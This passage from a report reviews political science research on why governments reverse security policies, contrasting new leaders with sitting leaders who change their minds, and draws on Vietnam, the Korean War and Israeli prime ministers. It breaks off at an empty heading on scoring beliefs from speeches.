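# New leaders or changed minds: where reversals in security policy come from, and when persuasion on AI can work

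## What counts as a reversal, and the routes by which one can happen

A state's security policy is the course it follows toward rivals, allies and threats abroad. Most such policies outlast the people who began them, because ministries build routines around them and allies rely on them in their own plans. But governments occasionally reverse them. Egypt made peace with Israel in the 1970s after decades of war, and the Soviet Union gave up its confrontation with the West after 1985. Political scientists disagree about what causes these reversals.

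Their disagreement matters in practice to anyone who wants a government to reverse a security policy, whether on nuclear weapons or advanced AI. That person can try to persuade the present leader or prepare for the next one. The second option depends on turnover, the replacement of a country's top leader. The American withdrawal from Afghanistan suggests how hard the choice is. Resistance to changing course was enormous even after years of failed efforts to stabilise the country (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Donald Trump's administration began the withdrawal and Joe Biden's finished it, so neither president alone accounts for the outcome.

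### How large a change has to be

In *Changing Course* (1990), Charles Hermann sorted foreign policy changes into four levels and illustrated them with American policy in Vietnam. Haesebrouck and Joly's review of the field, *Foreign Policy Change* (2020), calls his scale the most influential to date.

The smallest change is an adjustment, where a government increases or reduces what it is already doing for the same purpose. Washington wanted a South Vietnam independent of the North and aligned with the United States, and it sent growing military aid for that purpose in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In a programme change, the government keeps its goal but uses a new instrument, as when American combat troops arrived in 1965, or when Washington later handed the fighting back to the South Vietnamese army. In a goal change, the government replaces or abandons its purpose. Hermann places this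 at the point where American policymakers doubted that South Vietnam could hold out and chose to accept its defeat rather than send the troops back.

The largest change on the scale is one of international orientation, in which a state shifts many policies at once along with its role in the world. Hermann thought it debatable whether the Vietnam War had produced such a change in the United States, though the country did become warier of using force in Angola, Central America and the Middle East. Burma is a clearer example. General Ne Win and his Revolutionary Council took the country into deep isolation, though no new outside pressure forced them to.

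In this report, a "reversal" is a change in the goals or basic orientation of a state's security policy, not only in its effort or methods. Hermann's definition of a major redirection is broader and includes programme changes, which are changes of method. It covers both the dispatch of US combat troops to Vietnam in 1965 and the abandonment of the war's aim, although only the abandonment would satisfy someone who wanted the policy to end. The narrower definition also selects the harder cases. Hermann inferred from studies of bureaucracy that resistance grows with the size of the change, so governments change programmes more easily than goals, and goals more easily than orientation.

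In practice it can be hard to tell a reversal from a programme change, partly because a reversal can be gradual. In 1988 Denmark ended its "footnote policy" of attaching formal reservations to NATO decisions, and two years later it sent a warship to help monitor United Nations sanctions against Iraq. Haesebrouck and Joly read the two decisions as steps in one slow change of direction. Either step alone might look like only a programme change.

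Many of the best-known reversals are part of a rapprochement, in which former rivals establish better working relations. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, notes that a rapprochement may produce only a cold peace. It may not involve a reversal, since a government can negotiate with a rival it still hopes to defeat. Scholars of rapprochement divide leaders into hawks, who favour confrontation with rivals, and doves, who favour compromise.

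### Four routes to a reversal

The most visible route is a new leader with a new support base, meaning the social groups, party or faction a leader depends on to stay in power. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about the book she wrote with Ashley Leeds, Mattes (2023) explains that different groups want different things from foreign policy, so a leader who answers to new groups has reason to change it. Israel's 1993 Oslo Accords with the Palestine Liberation Organization fit this pattern. Jonathan Rynhold, cited by Haesebrouck and Joly, judged the electoral victory of Israel's left-wing parties a vital precondition for the accords.

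A new leader can also arrive with the old support base, as when one party chief succeeds another. The QoG Institute's *Change in Source of Leader Support* describes data in which Mattes, Leeds and Naoko Matsumura recorded whether each new leader depended on essentially the same groups as the predecessor or on different ones. A successor with the same backers may still hold different beliefs. The successor also usually carries less culpability, meaning personal responsibility for having begun a policy, as domestic audiences see it. Bar-Siman-Tov notes in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution* that these audiences often expect a new leader to try something new. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the same Communist Party as his predecessors, though scholars dispute how much of his policy he brought into office.

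The leader stays in office on the remaining routes. In conversion, a sitting leader's beliefs change, and the leader reverses policy as a result. Hermann was especially interested in what he called self-correcting change, in which a government decides that a course it set is wrong. His examples include Fidel Castro, who had promoted the export of revolution by force and then changed his mind, and Richard Nixon, who opened relations with China after a career of seeing communism as a single aggressive movement. Nixon is an awkward example because he inherited the China policy he overturned, having taken office in 1969 after eight years of Democratic presidents. A researcher who sorts reversals by turnover could just as well attribute his to a new leader.

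Hermann also describes how a sitting president was persuaded. After the Philippine opposition leader Benigno Aquino was murdered in August 1983, more and more American officials turned against President Ferdinand Marcos, but Ronald Reagan, who was personally close to Marcos, did not. His senior advisers finally convinced him at a White House meeting in February 1986, long after most of them had made up their own minds. Dropping Marcos was probably too small a change to count as a reversal, since the United States kept its alliance with the Philippines. But the episode shows how long a president's closest advisers may need to change his mind.

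The last route is tactical adjustment, in which a sitting leader changes policy because incentives have changed, while the leader's underlying beliefs stay the same. Hermann points out that a government may alter its foreign policy to stave off defeat by its opponents, or because the groups it needs have changed their views. A shock from abroad can have a similar effect by opening a policy window, a short period in which a change that was blocked becomes politically possible. When Olaf Scholz became German chancellor in December 2021, Mattes expected little change from his coalition because his party, the Social Democrats, had also governed under Angela Merkel. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and Scholz announced that Germany would send Ukraine weapons for the first time. Mattes attributes this change to the invasion, but it is harder to say whether the invasion altered Scholz's beliefs or only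 the pressures on him.

### Learning and tactical adjustment

Scholars who try to separate conversion from tactical adjustment usually rely on the idea of learning. In *Learning and foreign policy*, Jack Levy (1994) treated learning as something individuals do. On his definition, which Bar-Siman-Tov adopts, people learn when they observe and interpret experience and as a result change their beliefs, become more or less confident in them, or develop new beliefs, skills or procedures. The lesson need not be correct, and Levy thought incorrect learning was an important source of policy change.

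He distinguished two kinds of learning. In causal learning, people change their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, a leader who thought threats make a rival back down may come to think they make it arm faster. In diagnostic learning, people change their view of the situation or of other people, as when a leader concludes that a rival is weaker or less hostile than it had seemed.

In Levy's account, as Bar-Siman-Tov sets it out, learning changes policy in four stages. First, experience changes a leader's beliefs. Second, the leader recognises that the government's objectives require a different policy. Third, he or she has to be willing to act, get past the obstacles and build a wide consensus. Fourth, political institutions have to mobilise the support that turns the new belief into a new policy. Conversion requires all four stages, so a leader can have a change of mind without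 the government changing its policy if the process stops after the first.

A government makes a tactical adjustment when it responds to events without questioning its beliefs about cause and effect. Bar-Siman-Tov, following the political scientist Ernst Haas, calls this adaptation. The government may replace a method that has failed or even adopt new ends, and Haas still counts this as adaptation as long as its underlying beliefs stay the same. A change of goal is therefore enough to establish a reversal, but it does not prove that the government's beliefs have changed. For example, a government that has fought an unsuccessful war may limit its aims and wait for a better moment, while still believing that only force will get it what it wants.

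The terms are easy to confuse. Bar-Siman-Tov also uses "tactical learning" to mean a modest change of belief, such as the conclusion that war is no longer worthwhile, which is different from tactical adjustment. Levy calls the subject a conceptual minefield in his subtitle, and Zaki, in the later *Policy Learning*, uses the same image for the overlapping terms in the wider study of public policy.

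Even with clear terms, it is hard to tell whether a leader has changed his or her mind or is responding to new incentives. A lost war can change both beliefs and incentives in the same month. Leaders also have reasons to misdescribe themselves. One who bends to pressure may profess conviction to reassure a former enemy, while one who has changed his or her mind may claim continuity to avoid admitting a mistake. Scholars interpret Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who went to war with Israel in 1973 and later travelled to Jerusalem to seek peace, in different ways. Hermann lists him among leaders who corrected their own course, but leaves open whether he had rethought the conflict. Goldfien classes him as a dove. If Sadat already favoured compromise when he went to war, he could have made the journey without changing his mind.

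Researchers have tried to measure beliefs more directly by using speeches to assess a leader's operational code, meaning the leader's beliefs about political conflict and how to act in it. They can compare the resulting scores over time, but leaders give speeches for effect and often do not write them. Levy warned that the structure of a person's beliefs is difficult and slow to measure and requires a great deal of data. Private records showing that the belief changed before the policy did would be better evidence, as would a leader keeping to the new course after the pressure had lifted.

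Levy raises a further complication in a note. If a leader simply revises probabilities as evidence comes in, as Bayesian statistics prescribes, the leader's beliefs change, but they follow so directly from events that they have no independent effect on policy. Levy thought this kind of updating closer to adjustment than to learning. A leader can therefore sincerely change their mind even when circumstances explain the reversal. Real leaders may not fit this model, however. Robison (2010), in *Experiential learning of U.S. presidents in the foreign policy decision-making context*, concluded that American presidents do not smoothly translate events into beliefs and then into policy.

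### Two questions about turnover

People who argue about new leaders often confuse the share of reversals that follow turnover with the likelihood of a reversal after turnover. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 years of government across a group of countries.

| Kind of year | Years | Reversals | Chance of a reversal in one such year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new leader's first year | 100 | 10 | 10% |
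| Any later year | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| All years | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

Of the 40 reversals, 10 follow turnover, and leaders past their first year carried out the other 30. These leaders account for most reversals because later years are much more common than first years, but a reversal is three times as likely in a new leader's first year as in any later one. An advocate could therefore cite the totals as a reason to work on incumbents, or the yearly rate as a reason to wait for a successor. Three later years together offer about the same chance of a reversal as one first year, and nine in ten new leaders reverse nothing in their first year.

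The result also depends on how long a leader counts as new. If researchers attribute everything a leader does in the first four years to turnover, many of the 30 later reversals would also count as turnover. Every leader starts out new, so all 30 would count if the period were long enough.

Much of the published research can answer only the question about shares because, as Haesebrouck and Joly found, scholars have mainly selected clear cases of change. An older set of studies that Hermann discusses has the same limit. Kalevi Holsti and his colleagues examined eight cases of countries realigning their foreign policy, and rated the personality and perceptions of decision-makers a powerful explanation in seven. The next most common factor, non-military threats, reached that rating in four. The comparison leaves out leaders with similar perceptions who did not change policy.

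To estimate how likely a reversal is after turnover, researchers also need to count the successions after which little changed. Mattes gives two examples. Many observers expected Giorgia Meloni to move Italy away from the European Union and closer to Russia, but in her first year she did neither. Rodrigo Duterte announced that the Philippines would distance itself from the United States, but it didn't, because the alliance was so ingrained in the bureaucracy. Mattes and Leeds included such cases by studying every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. Some of the changes they measured, such as shifts in voting at the United Nations, can fall well short of a reversal.

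Even a reliable figure for the years after turnover would not show that new leaders cause reversals. Suppose a war goes badly, voters throw out the party that began it, and the winner makes peace. The failing war may have caused both changes, and the old leader might have had to make peace too. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the conditions that change policy also determine who leads.

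There are three competing explanations for reversals. The first is that they come mainly from new leaders, whose beliefs or support bases differ from their predecessors'. The second is that sitting leaders can learn from experience, especially failure, and use their existing authority to change course. The third is that reversals come from circumstances, such as military defeat or economic decline, that would have pushed any leader the same way.

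## The case that reversals come from new leaders

Scholars who attribute most reversals to new leaders think leaders find it hard to undo their own policies. They interpret events through beliefs they formed years earlier, audiences at home blame them for what they began, and the officials around them may have their own reasons to carry on. A change of leader can remove all these obstacles at once. On this view, someone who wants a reversal should focus less on persuading the current leader than on what the next one already believes.

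### Beliefs formed before office

Henry Kissinger wrote that the convictions leaders form before high office are "the intellectual capital they will consume" while they hold it. In *Transformative Choices* (2009), Saunders tested a version of this idea on American military interventions. She divided leaders by where they think threats come from. Internally focused leaders trace a country's dangerous behaviour, or its vulnerability to a takeover, to its domestic institutions. Externally focused leaders look at its foreign policy and alliances, and care much less about how it governs itself.

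Saunders argued that this belief affects interventions in two ways. Internally focused leaders see more to gain from rebuilding another country's institutions. They also appoint staff and fund programmes for this work before any crisis begins, so it looks cheaper and more likely to succeed when a crisis comes. She therefore predicted that internally focused leaders would choose "transformative" interventions, which aim to change the target country's institutions, and that externally focused leaders would choose "nontransformative" ones, which aim only to defeat an enemy or settle a dispute.

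To test the prediction, Saunders needed evidence of leaders' beliefs that was separate from the decisions she wanted to explain. Presidents in a crisis may say whatever justifies a choice they have already made, so she used archives and histories from the years before each man became president. She looked at what he thought made another country a threat, whether he paid attention to poorer countries' institutions or only to their alignment, and what he thought foreign aid was for. Views on aid are useful evidence because they show how someone understands threats without committing him to a way of fighting wars.

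She mainly compared John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson on Vietnam. This pairing avoids much of the selection effect. Johnson belonged to Kennedy's party, had served as his vice president and kept many of his advisers. He became president because Kennedy was assassinated, so voters had not picked him to change the war.

As a congressman in 1951, Kennedy blamed a crisis over British oil interests in Iran partly on corrupt and inefficient government there. Later that year he toured the Middle East and Asia for seven weeks and saw the British fighting guerrillas in Malaya by resettling villagers and building local institutions. In 1954, when Washington debated whether to rescue the French army at Dien Bien Phu, he argued that the war in Indochina was "an internal one". Johnson, who was in the Senate during those years, concentrated on conventional military strength. During the 1954 crisis in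 Guatemala, he sponsored a resolution against outside interference in the hemisphere, but he told a constituent that he did not know the names or characters of the Guatemalan rebels.

Saunders found that both men acted in office much as their records suggested. In 1961 Kennedy repeatedly resisted proposals to send conventional troops to Vietnam and asked for plans to fight the insurgency by political means as well. By March 1962 American policy rested on the Strategic Hamlet Program, which aimed to protect villagers and build local governments that responded to their needs. The program failed, and in 1963 Kennedy considered removing South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, whom he saw as an obstacle to reform.

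Johnson had opposed a coup against Diem as vice president. Two days after Kennedy's death, he told his advisers that he wanted to win the war and put less effort into "so-called social reforms". In 1965 he bombed North Vietnam and sent American troops to find and kill insurgents in the South, although some officials still argued for a strategy centred on protecting the population.

Some of the evidence fits less well. In 1964 Johnson talked about sending Americans trained in civil administration to help run the hamlets, and in April 1965 he approved 41 nonmilitary measures. Saunders gives these little weight because Johnson kept them separate from the military plan. From late 1965 his government put more effort into winning over the rural population, but officials called this the "other war", and it too stayed outside the main strategy. Saunders finds only limited evidence that the war changed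 Johnson's underlying beliefs.

Saunders connects this persistence to the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that people interpret new information through the beliefs they already have. In Vietnam, for example, a president who blamed South Vietnam's government for the insurgency could take the loss of a district as proof that reform was overdue, while one who blamed the North could take the same loss as proof that the North needed bombing. Both would have followed the news closely and become more confident in their existing views.

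Jervis also distinguished beliefs that people use to test reality from beliefs that serve social and psychological purposes. Contrary evidence may have even less effect on the second kind. For example, if a belief keeps a leader on good terms with political allies, its accuracy may not be the main reason the leader holds it.

### How much prior beliefs explain

Saunders later expanded her research into a book that also covers Dwight Eisenhower. Logevall, MacDonald and colleagues (2012) debated the book in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 8*. MacDonald asked how leaders could rationally calculate the costs and benefits of a war yet fail to weigh the evidence for their own beliefs. Saunders replied that she saw beliefs as "a thumb on the scale". In her view, leaders notice plain facts such as terrain and distance, but their beliefs affect how much they value a result and how well they have prepared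 for it.

MacDonald also objected that the war had changed by the time Johnson escalated it. In September 1964 North Vietnam's leaders decided to commit their regular army, and by the following spring seven more regiments had moved south. Another reviewer, Thomas Schwartz, pointed out that Diem's overthrow had changed conditions in the South. Either development might have pushed Kennedy towards conventional force too. Saunders replied that Johnson, as vice president, had disagreed with Kennedy's approach when both men were looking at the same war. This is good evidence that their beliefs differed, but it can't establish what Kennedy would have done in 1965.

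Dan Reiter, another of the reviewers, asked where the beliefs had come from. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson had all lived through the Second World War, after which the United States helped turn Germany and Japan into peaceful democracies. If leaders drew their beliefs from experience, all three should have favoured transforming other countries, but only Kennedy did. Neither party nor military service explains the difference, since Kennedy and Johnson were both Democrats and all three men had served. In Logevall's summary, Reiter found that studying the years before they became president was of "limited utility" for explaining why they came to different views.

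Saunders replied that she had deliberately left the origins of beliefs aside. Leaders in her cases had reached their beliefs by several independent paths, which she took as a sign that the beliefs were not a stand-in for some deeper cause. Her answer reasonably defends the claim that beliefs matter once a leader has them. Reiter's point still matters to anyone planning around a succession, because a candidate's party, generation and career may reveal little about how he or she understands threats. An observer therefore has to study what the candidate has said and done.

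Leaders' beliefs can also change. Kennedy moved towards arms control after the Cuban missile crisis. George W. Bush criticised nation-building as a candidate in 2000, but after the invasion of Iraq in 2003 his government tried to rebuild the Iraqi state. Saunders left open whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed his beliefs. She noted that the original plan was to remove Saddam Hussein and leave Iraqi institutions largely in place, so Bush may have kept his old view until conditions in Iraq forced him to act against it.

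A larger difficulty in using Vietnam to explain reversals is that Johnson's escalation was only a programme change on Hermann's scale, since he kept Kennedy's goal of a non-communist South Vietnam. Saunders's comparison is therefore evidence that a successor's beliefs can affect how a country fights, but Johnson still continued Kennedy's policy. He had publicly promised continuity, and Saunders thinks he felt pressure to provide it.

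Other people in government can also hold a new president to an existing course. Saunders's later book, which Karlin and Burrows review in *Elizabeth Saunders’ “The Insiders’ Game”*, is about how legislators, military leaders and civilian officials constrain presidents in war.

### Blame for the war

A new leader may find it easier to change course because they are less culpable for the existing policy, even if they hold the same beliefs as their predecessor. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) studies this effect in wars. It counts leaders as culpable if they were in office when the war began, or if they took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. This includes a vice president who succeeds a culpable president, but not an opposition leader who wins an election during the war.

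A leader who began a war that is going badly may expect to lose office for accepting poor terms. That leader has little to gain from accepting a modest defeat, because fighting on might bring victory, and if it brings a worse defeat, the leader would have lost office anyway. A successor who wasn't responsible for the war can accept the modest defeat and blame the predecessor.

In the slides *Understanding Leader Behavior*, Croco describes data on 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. She found that domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost and to spare nonculpable ones. Culpable leaders were also more likely to end their wars on favourable terms. Their decision to keep fighting is therefore not always a mistake for their country, though many people may die for the better result.

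She also analysed the wars month by month. A culpable leader's odds of fighting on, rather than settling for a loss or a draw, were about twice those of a nonculpable leader. The ratio was similar, though statistically weaker, after she controlled for differences such as military capabilities and the enemy's war aims. Every leader in office at the start of a war is culpable by definition, so comparing only those who took power during a war is more informative. Among them the ratio was about 2.7, or 6.6 with the same controls. These estimates vary too widely to be precise, but in all of them culpable leaders were more likely to fight on.

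A selection effect could produce the same pattern. If failing wars tend to bring nonculpable leaders to power, these leaders will settle more often simply because they inherit worse wars. She checked whether recent battlefield performance or the previous leader's removal because of the war predicted whether a new leader would be culpable. Neither had a statistically significant effect. But the test had only 96 cases, and its margins of error are wide enough to include a fairly large effect.

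The totals look less favourable to the case for new leaders. Of the 107 leaders who were in office when their side lost a war, 82 had also been in office when it began. Only 15 were replacements with no political tie to a culpable leader.

This does not contradict the monthly results, because many wars end before anyone has time to replace the leader. The political scientist Slantchev notes in a review of two books on how wars end that most wars last less than six months. Culpability therefore matters most to an advocate when a policy has already lasted for years.

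Being free of blame for a war does not make a leader want to end it. Richard Nixon inherited the Vietnam War when he took office in January 1969, but his government did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973. Barack Obama inherited the war in Afghanistan and sent more troops in his first year. A new leader with little culpability is hurt less by a poor settlement, but may still believe in the war or fear the consequences of losing it. Croco's later book, *Peace at What Price?*, applies the argument about culpability to the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

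### Korea and the death of Stalin

A country may need a new group of people making its foreign policy before a war can end. Stanley (2009), in *Ending the Korean War*, calls this group the governing coalition. It is smaller than a support base, so a country can get a new one while the same party stays in power.

Stanley began from a common theory of war, in which fighting teaches both sides how strong they are until they can agree on terms. Long stalemates are a puzzle for this theory, since neither side should need years to learn that it cannot win. She identified three obstacles that can keep a war going:

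- **Preference:** leaders benefit from the war and do not want it to end.
- **Information:** leaders fail to learn from events because they get poor reports, watch the wrong indicators or have biases.
- **Entrapment:** leaders want to end the war, but people at home or allies abroad prevent them.

In her book *Paths to Peace*, Stanley argues that these obstacles become institutionalised over time, which makes a longer war harder to end.

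The Korean War began in June 1950, and by spring 1951 the two sides had fought to a stalemate near the 38th parallel. They opened armistice talks in July and eventually settled everything except the fate of prisoners. About 47,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners said they would violently resist going home. President Harry Truman insisted on giving them a choice, while the communist negotiators demanded the return of every prisoner under the Geneva Convention. The war continued for another 15 months over this issue, and the final terms differed little from those on offer in July 1951.

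Stanley found all three obstacles at work. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, was benefiting from the war and did not want it to end. China had come to favour a compromise, but Stalin used its dependence on Soviet aid to keep it fighting. Truman's officials saw the war as part of a communist expansion controlled by Moscow, so they missed China's change of position. Truman had also made it a public principle that prisoners could choose whether to return home, without thinking through how the communist side would react, and he could not easily back down.

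Eisenhower won the presidential election in November 1952 after promising to go to Korea. Barnes explains in *Ending the Korean War* that Eisenhower's victory affected the war before he took office. American allies feared that the former general would extend the fighting to China, and they wanted a settlement before he could. On 3 December the United Nations General Assembly adopted an Indian resolution that would place the prisoners with a neutral commission after a ceasefire. Truman's government had resisted this plan for weeks. It gave way only after the Soviet foreign minister denounced the resolution, because it then believed that the communist side would never accept it. China and North Korea did reject it.

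Eisenhower took office in January 1953 without a specific plan, and at first he continued Truman's limited war in Korea. Stalin died on 5 March. American RadioWorks reports that, according to Soviet archives, his successors formally decided two weeks later to end the war. At the end of March the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed sending prisoners who refused to go home to a neutral country. This was a large concession, because the communist side had never accepted that such prisoners existed.

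The new American president was slower to compromise. After full talks resumed, his negotiators made a proposal further from the Indian resolution than any earlier one. Britain and other allies objected strongly, and Washington returned to terms close to the resolution. It also hinted that it would escalate the war if the communist side refused. The communist negotiators accepted within days, and the military commanders signed the armistice on 27 July.

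Barnes concludes that new leaders in both Washington and Moscow were necessary but not enough, because the two sides still needed a formula for the prisoners. India's resolution had supplied one before either new leader took power. It looked like a failure in December, but by June it had become the basis of an agreement. People who want a policy changed may therefore have good reason to work out a detailed proposal even while the current leaders reject it.

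Of the two successions, Stalin's death is the better evidence that new leaders matter. As Slantchev notes, the war did not cause it, so there is little danger of a selection effect. Voters, however, chose Eisenhower partly out of frustration with Korea. Slantchev gives Winston Churchill's appointment in May 1940 as another such case, when Britain replaced a government with discredited policies. Truman's preferred successor, Adlai Stevenson, had supported the existing strategy in Korea. But he too would have faced a Soviet leadership that wanted peace, and he might have reached the same armistice.

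Slantchev also doubts that Stalin could have trapped China in the war, because a threat to withdraw military aid would have meant little once the fighting had stopped. He suggests a simpler account, though he does not claim that it is what happened. In this account, Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, kept fighting for domestic reasons, and the communist governments moved towards agreement when Eisenhower threatened to escalate. Eisenhower could threaten this because Truman's unpopular mobilisation had by then produced the necessary forces. The timing counts against part of this account, since Zhou made his main concession weeks before the American hints in May. But the communist governments could have feared Eisenhower's intentions from the day of his election.

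Stalin's successors came from his own party and inner circle, so the Soviet Union changed course without a new support base. If the Soviet Union counted as a belligerent, they would also be culpable on Croco's definition, yet they decided on peace within two weeks of Stalin's death. The historian William Stueck, whose account Barnes summarises, thinks they wanted calm abroad while they dealt with an overstretched economy and competed to replace Stalin. The economic strain had begun under Stalin and had not led him to end the war, but the competition for power began only when he died. The turnover may therefore have changed Soviet policy by giving leaders new incentives, whether or not their beliefs differed from his.

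It is also doubtful that either government reversed its policy in 1953. Eisenhower accepted a divided Korea and defended the prisoners' right to choose whether to return home, as Truman had. The Soviet Union stopped prolonging the war but continued its wider confrontation with the West for more than thirty years.

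## The case that sitting leaders change their minds

New leaders helped end the Korean War, but sitting leaders have also given up positions they had defended themselves. Just after winning Israel's election in June 1992, Yitzhak Rabin promised not to negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). A year later he was negotiating with it, according to *Israel's Wayward Prime Ministers*, a Middle East Forum opinion article that accuses him of breaking his word. Rabin explained that he had found no other Palestinians to deal with.

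Scholars who emphasise conversion think leaders like Rabin learn mainly from failure. The person responsible for a policy sees its results up close and, after enough disappointments, may ask whether the beliefs behind it were wrong. Such a leader already controls the government, so does not have to win office before changing the policy.

Aronoff, in *The Political Psychology of Israeli Prime Ministers*, defends this view against the many scholars who concluded that a country has to replace its hard-liners before it can make peace. She accepts that the enemy and the wider region have to change as well. But a generation can pass between such changes and cooperation with the enemy, which suggests that a leader also has to notice them. She thinks leaders can interpret the same events very differently.

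She opens her book with a remark by Shlomo Ben-Ami, Israel's foreign minister at the Camp David negotiations in 2000, that hawks made the major breakthroughs towards peace between Israel and its neighbours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six prime ministers in her study started out as hawks, so any who made peace had to be a former hawk. It is more useful to ask why some of them changed and others didn't.

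### What makes conversion likelier

Aronoff thinks leaders are more likely to convert if they have only a weak commitment to a rigid ideology, or are committed to a pragmatic one. Thinking mainly about the present or the future also helps, as do a willingness to take risks and the emotional intelligence to hear from people with different opinions. Leaders also need either a flexible mind or an influential adviser who sees the enemy differently.

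Ideology matters partly because it affects whether a leader notices failure and can learn from it. Suppose ten years of military pressure have not made an enemy give in. A leader who expected to win within a few years will conclude that the strategy has failed, but one whose ideology places victory in the distant future may conclude only that it needs more time.

Aronoff finds this kind of patience in the traditional ideology of Likud, Israel's main right-wing party. In a 1923 essay, Vladimir Jabotinsky, whose ideas shaped the party, argued that Jews could reach an agreement with the Arabs only from behind an "iron wall" of military strength. He expected the Arabs to attack the wall until repeated defeats convinced them they could not destroy the Jewish state. On this view, peace was distant and Israel could be fairly secure without it, so a leader had little reason to take risks for it.

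How far leaders can change their minds also depends on their ideology's goals. A leader whose goal is security can change his or her mind about what security requires. Leaders who want to keep a particular piece of land have less room, because a kinder view of the people who also claim it would threaten the goal itself. Aronoff also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Leaders committed to keeping the land will see a withdrawal as a certain loss in exchange for an uncertain peace. Foreign pressure will have little effect on leaders whose ideology portrays the whole world as hostile, since they already count the foreigners as adversaries.

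Leaders with the same ideology still change at different speeds, which Aronoff attributes to personality. She pays particular attention to how people think about time. A leader who treats a violent past as ongoing will expect the enemy to behave as it always has, even after it has become more moderate. An adviser with a different view may offset some of this rigidity, but only if the leader listens.

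A leader can be weakly committed to an ideology and still care about the subject. All the prime ministers Aronoff studied cared intensely about the conflict and knew a great deal about it. She cites the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that well-informed people are less likely to change their attitudes. If he is right, these men were unlikely to change their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev came to foreign policy with fewer fixed views. Janice Gross Stein called him an "uncommitted thinker" and traced his new ideas partly to the failed Soviet war in Afghanistan.

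### Six Israeli prime ministers

In December 1987 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza began the uprising known as the first intifada. Four of the six men Aronoff studied were then in the same Israeli cabinet. Yitzhak Shamir was prime minister, Rabin was defence minister, Shimon Peres was foreign minister and Ariel Sharon was trade minister. The other two, Benjamin Netanyahu and Ehud Barak, became prime minister in the 1990s.

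Aronoff assessed each man's ideology, including its goals and its view of time. She then looked at his personality, including whether he referred more to the past, the present or the future when he explained events and decisions. To judge whether he believed the ideology or only found it useful, she asked when he had acquired it, how others had reinforced it, and whether it had kept him from achieving other things he wanted.

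Shamir's record suggests that he was sincere. Aronoff titles her chapter on him "Once a Hawk, Always a Hawk". In 1991 and 1992 the United States would not guarantee $10 billion in loans to house Soviet immigrants unless Shamir stopped building settlements in the occupied territories. He refused, and went into the 1992 election without the guarantees. After he lost, the newspaper *Maariv* quoted him as saying that he would have drawn out talks on Palestinian autonomy for ten years while more Israelis settled in the West Bank. A leader who thinks this way has no reason to see a stalemate as a failure.

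Rabin had been in charge of suppressing the intifada. His Labor Party cared more about security than about keeping all the land, so he could change his policy without giving up his main goal. As prime minister he first continued the Washington talks that Shamir had begun with Palestinians who did not formally represent the PLO. Those talks made little progress, and in 1993 he approved the Oslo Accords with the PLO itself. People who say that leaders learn from failure have this kind of sequence in mind. But Rabin explained that he had found nobody else to deal with, which leaves open how much he learned. He may have come to see the PLO as a partner, or he may have still seen it as an enemy and concluded that he had no alternative.

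Sharon's change of mind is harder to explain by party, since he led Likud. In January 2003 he won an election against a Labor candidate who proposed to withdraw from Gaza. By the end of that year he had announced his own withdrawal plan, and in 2005 he removed every Israeli settlement there. Likud resisted him so strongly that he left the party. He had long defended settlements mainly for security reasons, whereas Shamir thought Israel had a right to the land. In Aronoff's terms, Sharon's goal was more adaptable.

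It's less clear that Sharon had changed his mind about the Palestinians. His adviser Dov Weisglass told the newspaper *Haaretz* in October 2004 that the withdrawal would freeze the peace process and so prevent the creation of a Palestinian state. If that was Sharon's purpose too, he gave up Gaza to keep more of the West Bank. The withdrawal would then be a tactical adjustment, even though he lost his party over it.

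Netanyahu also made concessions. He handed over most of Hebron in 1997, agreed to further withdrawals in 1998, and accepted the idea of a demilitarised Palestinian state in 2009. The Middle East Forum article lists him and Rabin among four prime ministers who each turned out more willing to compromise than he had promised. If all four moved the same way, their personalities may have mattered less than the pressures of the job. But their concessions differed greatly in size. Rabin recognised the PLO, while Netanyahu adjusted his policy under pressure without reversing it. He mostly carried out parts of agreements he had inherited, and in 2015 he said that no Palestinian state would be created while he was prime minister.

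### The conversion of Shimon Peres

Peres changed more than any of the others. Early in his career he helped create Israel's nuclear facility at Dimona, and he later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the Oslo Accords. In an essay for Cambridge University Press after Peres died in 2016, Aronoff traces the change through Peres's books. In *David's Sling* (1970), Peres described how Israel had built up its military. More than twenty years later, in *The New Middle East*, he urged Israel to take the initiative in making peace.

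According to Aronoff, Peres decided as early as 1982 that Israel would eventually have to negotiate with the PLO, ten years before Rabin did. He reasoned that land had once protected Israel because a tank attack took time to cross it, but that land could not stop missiles, nuclear weapons or terrorism. He concluded that diplomacy would now protect Israel better than territory. Peres's change of mind about what makes a country safe is an example of what Levy called causal learning.

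The political scientist Guy Ziv devoted a book to this conversion, *Why Hawks Become Doves*. According to Grobman's summary in *Interesting Reading* (2015), it examines why some Israeli leaders with right-wing pasts became dovish once in office and pursued dramatic changes in foreign policy. Ziv argues that this depends more on how leaders think than on their initial beliefs. In his view, leaders are more likely to revise their beliefs if they are open to new information and can see an issue from several sides, and Peres was unusual in both respects. This overlaps with Aronoff's idea of cognitive flexibility, but she puts more weight on ideology.

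Peres was probably sincere. He kept calling for a peace agreement through the second intifada of 2000 to 2005, when Palestinian attacks had made this much harder to defend at home. However, he was leader of the opposition in 1982 and foreign minister when Israel negotiated the Oslo Accords. He had changed his mind long before the negotiations, and he needed Rabin's approval to change the policy. His career is therefore strong evidence that a hawk can become a dove, but not that a sitting leader can convert. It may better illustrate how an adviser can matter. Peres supported the secret talks in Norway and brought them to Rabin, although the two were old rivals and Rabin did not much trust him.

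Aronoff's comparison has the great advantage of including leaders who did not convert, but six leaders are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially when she divides ideology into four parts. She also assessed each leader's personality knowing how his career had turned out, and it is easy to find flexibility in someone who changed. She fairly describes her work as building a theory. Testing that theory would require rating leaders on the same traits before anyone knew what they would do.

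### Scoring beliefs from speeches

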